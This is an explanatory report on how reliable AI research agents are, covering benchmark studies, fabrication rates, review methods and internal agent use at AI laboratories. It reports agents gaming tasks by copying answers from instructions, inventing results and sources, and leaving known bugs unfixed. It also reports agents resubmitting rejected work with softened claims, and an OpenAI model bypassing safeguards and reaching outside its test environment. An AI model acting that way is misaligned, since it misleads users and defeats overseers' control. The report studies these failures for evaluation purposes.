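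In some runs, agents got excellent scores without doing the research. In one task, an agent had to learn from training examples to predict an equation's solutions. The task's instructions happened to mention the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, and its error was close to zero. In another task, the program contained a search for the best error-correcting scheme, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer.

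According to Fei and colleagues, most of the failures occur because agents don't compare their results with their evidence and change course when the two disagree. They attribute this weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-scaffold pairings. But their design can't separate the effects of models and scaffolds, because no model ran in more than one scaffold and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. Each pairing also attempted each task only once, so the data don't show which failures would recur.

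### How often do agents make things up?

Fabrication varies much more between systems than the other failures. In AutoResearchEval, the judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The number of runs with invented sources ranged from 13 for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5-mini. Claims without support in the code or logs were nearly as frequent in the strongest systems as in the weakest.

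*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range with slightly older models. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents each attempted 13 computer-science topics three times, producing 117 papers. Two of the researchers jointly inspected every paper alongside the agent's files.

| Agent | Paper doesn't match files | Fake or incorrect references | Experiments too limited |
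|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude's fabrication rates in the two studies, 31% for Opus 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.8, are not comparable because the studies define fabrication differently. The ResearchArena figure counts any mismatch between a paper and its files, including a setting in the text that differs from the one in the code. AutoResearchEval puts many such mismatches in a separate category, which covers 72% of its runs. The reference column is similarly broad, because it includes real papers with wrong bibliographic details.

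Codex fabricated the least of the three agents, but its research wasn't the most thorough. It planned about six experiments per paper and often presented its work as a pilot study, which left few results to fabricate but also provided little evidence. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per paper, yet finished in 4.1 hours on average, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. In some papers, Kimi Code reported results for comparison methods it had never run. An overambitious plan may therefore be a warning sign of fabrication, though three agents are too few to establish this.

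Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their agents' two final papers, even though seven of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick or manipulate their statistics. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Both papers were still bad, so honest reporting alone doesn't make an agent's research reliable.

### Which failures can a user see?

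A user can notice some failures without understanding the research. Finding others requires the agent's files or knowledge of the field.

| Failure | Example | How a user could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Rented machines that keep restarting | Results are missing |
| Broken limit | Ten pages instead of nine | Count the pages |
| Poor use of resources | Stopping seven hours early after a rejection | Check the clock and the bill |
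| Invented number | Scores for a method the agent never ran | Compare the paper with the logs |
| Untested claim | A described procedure that isn't in the code | Read the paper beside the code |
| Flawed design | A broad conclusion from hand-picked data | Ask someone who knows the field |

Invented numbers, untested claims and flawed designs are silent failures. A flawed design is the hardest to catch because the conclusion can be wrong even when the numbers are real and the code matches the text. Flawed designs were the main problem in the shadow evaluations.

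#### Gaps in the source paper

Some silent failures begin in the paper an agent is trying to reproduce. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but withheld the original code and results. The agents had to write the analysis and fill in blank copies of the papers' tables. An independent institute had already confirmed that the results of all 48 papers were reproducible.

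The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of the remaining differences to papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly, and the second largest to errors by the agents.

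In one case, the paper didn't explain which code in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code assumed it was 100, but it was 200. Its program ran normally and produced a table of plausible numbers. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 assumed 200 and came closer to the published result.

It is uncertain how many of the errors were caused by the papers rather than the agents. GPT-5.4, which attributed the errors, was also one of the models tested. Better agents also had fewer errors attributed to the papers, because they filled the same gaps correctly more often. An agent could handle such a gap more reliably by stating its assumption in the report, so that a reader could check it.

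Repeating the analysis can help locate these gaps, because a difference between runs shows a user where to look for an unstated choice. Kohler's group ran two agents three times on 20 papers. The overall grades were stable, with more than 80% of tables varying by no more than one letter grade, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly from the same agent's estimate in another run.

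### Who catches silent failures?

#### The agent itself

In AutoResearchEval, agents often found their own mistakes and did nothing about them. On a task to forecast the load on heating and cooling systems, an agent noticed that its baseline method was broken. One line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on the faulty comparison.

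An agent's self-review doesn't help unless something forces the report to change. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing model rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents kept submitting softened versions of the same paper, and their final reports cited a more favourable verdict from one of the outside services.

Self-checking worked better on narrow factual questions. In the shadow evaluations, the main agents delegated some work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents had been told to double-check this work, and they caught all five cases before the final draft. Comparing a reported number with a file is much easier than deciding whether an experiment was worth running.

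#### AI reviewers

The favourable verdict came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. On average, human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, but the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between its averages for the rejected human papers (5.34) and the accepted ones (5.59).

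The service gives no verdict, so the researchers read its reviews and classified each as an acceptance or a rejection. It accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. At that rate, human reviewers would have accepted only about 41% of the papers that the service accepted. A favourable review from this service is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

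When AI reviewers could see the code and logs as well as the manuscripts, the three agents' average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and almost all of the papers ended up below the acceptance threshold. Presentation also mattered less. When the reviewers saw only the manuscripts, they gave Codex and Kimi Code higher scores on topics that need graphics processors, where their papers looked more polished, than on other topics. Once they could see the code and logs, they scored both agents lower on those topics than on the others.

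AI reviewers have other biases, with or without access to the files. They gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. In the shadow evaluations, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried the most serious ones among minor complaints. They also mostly chose "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Both papers were bad, so this experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

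#### Human experts

The original researchers could tell which objections mattered because they had spent months on the same questions. Such expertise is scarce, and ordinary peer review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Peer review also offers limited protection against invented results, because NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line.

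Outside experts often lack the material they need for a closer check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An expert can see from the code what a system can do, but needs a log to establish whether a particular number came from a particular run.

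### Do the proposed remedies work?

#### Requiring evidence before accepting a claim

Fei and colleagues suggest that if an agent's self-review finds a fatal flaw, the scaffold should refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They didn't test this. A similar rule could require the agent to link every claim to a completed run and its output. This would stop an agent from reporting experiments that never took place, but not from reporting bad ones. For example, the agent that copied the exact solution from its instructions could still have supplied working code and an accurate output.

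*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a research system that does not write a paper if no experiment produced a relevant measurement. On one statistics topic, SAGE used up its repair attempts and stopped without a paper. A version without the diagnostic system wrote one anyway, with claims that its experiments didn't support. Stopping without a paper is better for the user because the failure is visible.

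#### Tying reported numbers to logged values

SAGE also compares each number in a results table with the values its experiments recorded, allowing a difference of 1% for rounding. If it finds no match, it replaces the number with dashes. This check targets invented table entries and needs no judgment about the science.

SAGE's check on the numbers in a paper's tables doesn't cover the surrounding text. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 in a sentence, although SAGE had blanked the same value in the table as unverified. Another described a dataset called Friedman-1, but its code had used California housing data. The check can also remove correct results. A fault in how it read commas partly blanked the number 13,365,000, and one paper lost 24 genuine values before the researchers fixed it.

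#### Diagnosing a failed experiment

Many research agents respond to a failed experiment by writing one critique of what went wrong and trying again. If the critique is mistaken, they may adjust settings repeatedly when the whole experiment needs a new design. SAGE uses a more structured procedure:

1. If the experiment recorded no useful measurement, SAGE tries to repair the code.
2. Otherwise, a model proposes three to five explanations and cites evidence for each. An explanation may blame the method or the design of the experiment.
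3. A separate critic checks the evidence and scores how serious each problem is.
4. A fixed rule uses the top-scoring explanation to choose a repair, from a small adjustment to a new hypothesis.

Under the rule, if an experiment worked properly but found only a weak effect, SAGE has to refine the work instead of discarding the hypothesis. This addresses one of the mistakes in the shadow evaluations, where agents dropped good ideas after weak tests.

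Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of the same system that used ordinary single critiques, on 12 topics from machine learning, statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 topics (92%), while the single-critique version did so on 5 (42%). Infrastructure faults caused two of the single-critique version's failures. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 out of 10 and the other version on 5, which is still a large improvement, though the sample is small.

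The measure shows only that an experiment ran and recorded something, not that the experiment was well designed, that the number was right, or that the paper described the method truthfully. Many of the ordinary system's failures were easy to see, such as a program that stopped after 0.03 seconds with no results. Much of the rise from 42% to 92% therefore comes from repairing visible failures. Only 4 of the 12 topics passed SAGE's own quality checks without a flag.

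Other results suggest that the diagnosis adds something beyond code repair. An AI judge gave the full system's papers scores from 5 to 8 out of 10, but the scores ranged from 0 to 6 when the diagnosis was removed and the repair step was kept. Three reviewers with PhDs in machine learning also graded papers on the six machine-learning topics without knowing which system had written each one. They gave SAGE an average of 5.7 out of 10 and the ordinary system 3.0.

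An AI reviewer applying the standards of a major conference gave eight of SAGE's papers an average score of 2.25 out of 10. It criticized them for text that contradicted the blanked tables and for experiments that were too narrow, often run with a single random seed. Checking a paper against the logs can catch such contradictions, but it can't identify the further experiments a claim needs.

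## How much does unreliability limit agents at work in AI laboratories?

AI companies use agents for their own research, and OpenAI has published two accounts of how often those agents succeed. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On those that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent working alone still failed at most tasks of either length, yet OpenAI's researchers were using agents more and more.

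### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could establish. This probably leaves out many questions of judgment, such as whether an experiment was worth running. A classifier can also mistake a silent failure for a success. If it labeled 95% of real successes and 10% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 42%, and a measured rate of 35% would mean a true rate of about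 29%.

The September report counted a task as a success even if a researcher had helped. In the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, either to correct the "intern" or to add instructions.

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* instead gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* report further results from the update. The first three rows of the table cover broad categories, and the others cover specific kinds of work.

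| Work | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference code) | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing inference code, although programmers can test code automatically. An easy check reduces the harm from a failure but doesn't make the task easier for the agent.

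Even 79% is too low for some unattended work. If an agent checks a training run once a day and each check independently has a 79% chance of success, all seven checks in a week will succeed only 19% of the time. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes while a missed fault may waste days of computing.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some researchers said in the November report that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before using it in larger experiments. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

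People also still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in generating ideas for long.

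### Real work and benchmark horizons

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the laboratories' figures to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

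These horizons are much shorter than the ones METR measures on its benchmark tasks. Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the 80% horizon METR would measure for current models. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the real-work figure there, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times the real-work figure there. He concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

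OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the two groups of tasks typically take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes, which are the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Fitting METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| Horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

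The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. But these data cover only tasks of two hours or more, and the 80% horizon is far below that, so it is very sensitive to small errors. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

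#### Vague and impossible tasks

METR gives agents complete instructions for tasks that it knows are possible, but a researcher may ask for something vague, request a fix for a problem that has no solution, or change her mind halfway through. Lee notes that in a real workplace, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing at all.

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly reduce the 80% horizon. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Counting only the possible tasks would then raise the October horizon in the rough calculation from 16 to 26 minutes, or to 44 minutes if 20% were impossible. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an adjustment for vague tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so correcting his figure again would count them twice.

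These corrections still leave a large gap. They also matter less to a user who can't tell beforehand which of her requests are impossible, because she still has to deal with the agent's failures on those requests.

#### Whose working time?

The gap depends most on whose working time each horizon measures. METR times skilled people who usually don't know the code they work on, and Naam acknowledges that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, a tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33 to 3.3 at OpenAI and from 41 to about 4 at Google. Benchmark horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that pace they grow by a factor of 3.3 in only about six months.

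The September report describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If the estimates refer to an ordinary programmer, the correction doesn't apply and the whole gap remains. OpenAI could settle much of this uncertainty by timing both its own researchers and outside programmers on a sample of the tasks.

#### Any help counts as failure

In the November success rates, a task on which a researcher answered one question counts as a failure, just like a task the agent got completely wrong. In the earlier period, more than half of the successful long tasks involved help. If half still did in October, an autonomous success rate of 35% would mean a total success rate of about 70%, including tasks completed with help.

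Counting help as failure makes sense for comparison with METR's benchmark, where nobody helps the agent. It also suits someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight. But it understates how useful agents are to a researcher who checks in every hour and can restart a stalled project with a sentence. The rate also depends on the researcher's habits, because an impatient one may interrupt an agent that would have found its own mistake.

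#### Changes in delegation

The changes in delegation that OpenAI warns about could also explain some of the improvement since March. Between January and August, its researchers used agents more for every kind of research work, and use grew notably for technical help and monitoring, where success rates are high. If monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of tasks and the rest were inference code, overall success would rise from 30% to 41% at the rates in the November report, without any change in the agent.

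Researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks, which would push success rates down. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a four-hour monitoring task and a four-hour programming task are still very different. The improvement from 23% to 46% is large enough that better models probably account for much of it, but the published figures can't show how much.

Naam is right that time horizons measured on benchmarks are a poor guide to what someone can delegate inside a laboratory. His factor of 33 is less certain, because he compares an extrapolated benchmark score with real work that OpenAI timed and scored differently. But none of the uncertainties is a reason to think that agents can reliably complete a day's research work without help.

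### Why researchers use agents that often fail

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices. This rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. That month, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that would rather have six people with agents than ten without them must think agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

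This is good evidence that researchers value their agents, but weaker evidence of how much research the agents produce. The survey answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to lose a colleague. Respondents had also reorganised their work around agents, so three months without agents would include time to readjust. The spending was a real choice, because OpenAI could have used the computing for experiments or to serve customers. But list prices probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI, and researchers don't pay the bill.

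Some of agents' work is also quick to check. If an agent suggests a fix for a crashed experiment, a researcher can restart the experiment and see whether it runs. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for such problems noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Agents also let researchers try ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had time for. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an Anthropic researcher describes finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work.

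### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research overall at Anthropic, which success rates on individual tasks can't show. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's evidence included test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, agent spending, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews.

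METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR said other uncertainties meant the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

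If METR is right, agents can greatly speed up a laboratory before they are reliable enough to work alone. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assistance, with people still directing the work. Fully autonomous contributions were rare, though METR saw signs that they would become more important soon.

Ord, who proposed the half-life model, thinks the test scores exaggerate the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration from 1.9 times to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

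That reply can't settle the dispute for outsiders, because they can't inspect the missing evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up too.

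Part of the acceleration may have other causes. Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, and its progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. The capabilities index measures tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgment may not have sped up as much.

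#### What Claude leads

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from close to zero earlier in the year to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision, according to Infobae.

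The index measures how work is divided between Claude and people, not how often Claude's work is correct. If Claude led a quarter of the work and half of its results needed substantial correction, the index could still be 26%, even though the corrections would take up much of the time saved. Anthropic itself also produces the measurements and, as Naam complains, has released much less detailed data than OpenAI.

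Anthropic defined a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it reported that it was still below this threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has now crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. This is the company's own judgment, but it agrees with METR's central estimate.

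### When supervision cancels the gain

Researchers often misjudge how much time AI saves them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

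A twelvefold gain would also require almost everything in a researcher's day to become faster. The remaining work, including meetings, decisions, checking results and waiting for experiments, would have to fit into 8% of the time the whole job used to take. If checking and decisions used to take 20% of a researcher's time and agents didn't speed them up, the researcher could become at most five times as productive, even if agents did everything else instantly.

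METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

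#### The developer trial

They may have had in mind METR's 2025 trial, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmer thought it had taken about 80.

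The tools in that trial are now far out of date. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says newer data suggest a material speed-up. The follow-up study probably underestimated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part or left some of their work out of it. METR now considers this trial design unreliable. We can therefore infer little about current agents from the slowdown, but the trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

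#### A worked example

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. She spends 15 minutes giving the agent instructions and 68 minutes checking its result. If the result is wrong, she throws it away and does the task herself.

She always spends the first 83 minutes. In the 54% of cases where the agent fails, she also spends three hours doing the task herself, which adds an average of 97 minutes across all cases. Her average total is 180 minutes, the same as if she had never used the agent.

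If a task takes a researcher time *T* by hand and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the agent saves her time on average only if writing instructions and checking the result take less than *pT*. The table applies this rule to OpenAI's success rates, with *T* set to three hours for the shorter tasks and six for the longer ones.

| Task length | Break-even in March | Break-even in October |
|---|---|---|
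| 2–4 hours | 41 min | 83 min |
| 4–8 hours | 47 min | 126 min |

At the higher success rates, researchers could spend much more time supervising an agent and still save time overall. If the researcher in the example could check the agent's work on a three-hour task in 20 minutes, she would save an average of 48 minutes at the October success rate, but only 6 minutes at the March rate.

Undetected mistakes reduce the gain. Suppose her check misses 10% of wrong results, and each one it misses takes up eight hours of her time later, on top of the time to redo the task. That adds an average of 26 minutes per task, so the October break-even for three-hour tasks falls from 83 minutes to 57. But she may be able to repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, which would save some of the three hours.

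Running more agents at once doesn't remove this limit. If a researcher gives four agents a task each and spends 83 minutes on every one, she uses five and a half hours, which is as long as the work would have taken her by hand. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 16 agents at once on busy days in October. With 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, a researcher has at most 30 minutes for each. That is well below the break-even time for long tasks, so the agents would save her time on those if half an hour is enough to find the mistakes.

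Measures of output can leave out the work of checking it. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have made researchers there more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. The assumption about quality is doubtful, because eight times as much code needs eight times as much review, unless reviewers read it less carefully or leave some of the review to other agents.

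OpenAI similarly reports that researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but notes that they also had more computing power. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. Checking results is likely to be one of these tasks, because faster agents produce more results to check.

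### Rare failures that restrict use

An agent can also do its task well but cause harm by doing something it isn't allowed to do. Its average success rate then matters much less than how often it breaks a serious rule, because one incident can lead a laboratory to restrict everyone's use of the agent.

ChannelNews' *OpenAI suspend un modèle après plusieurs contournements de ses garde-fous* reports that in 2026 OpenAI suspended internal use of one of its most capable research models because it had bypassed safeguards and reached outside its test environment while pursuing its assigned goals. The model had previously disproved an Erdős conjecture that was almost 80 years old. OpenAI attributed the bypasses to the model's persistence in looking for another way when something blocks it, which also makes it useful on long problems.

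The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had wider effects. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments. It restored the service with much stricter controls, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Research teams also had to change how they worked, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong.

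On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing they used for experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but they offset about 85% of that drop by using other models more. The restriction therefore reduced the use of the strongest models much more than it did overall research activity.

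Heavy use makes even very rare failures a practical problem. Suppose a laboratory's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in a million ends in a serious breach. The laboratory should expect a breach about every 100 days. To average no more than one a year, it would need a rate of at most one in 3.65 million tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 11 million test runs without a breach, and the tests would have to resemble real work closely enough to provoke the same behaviour.

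No laboratory can realistically do that for every new model, so laboratories have to limit what agents can reach and stop them when they go too far. OpenAI has since restored limited internal access to the long-running model, and it now monitors everything the model does during a task and has better ways to interrupt it. According to ChannelNews, the company has seen no serious bypass since.
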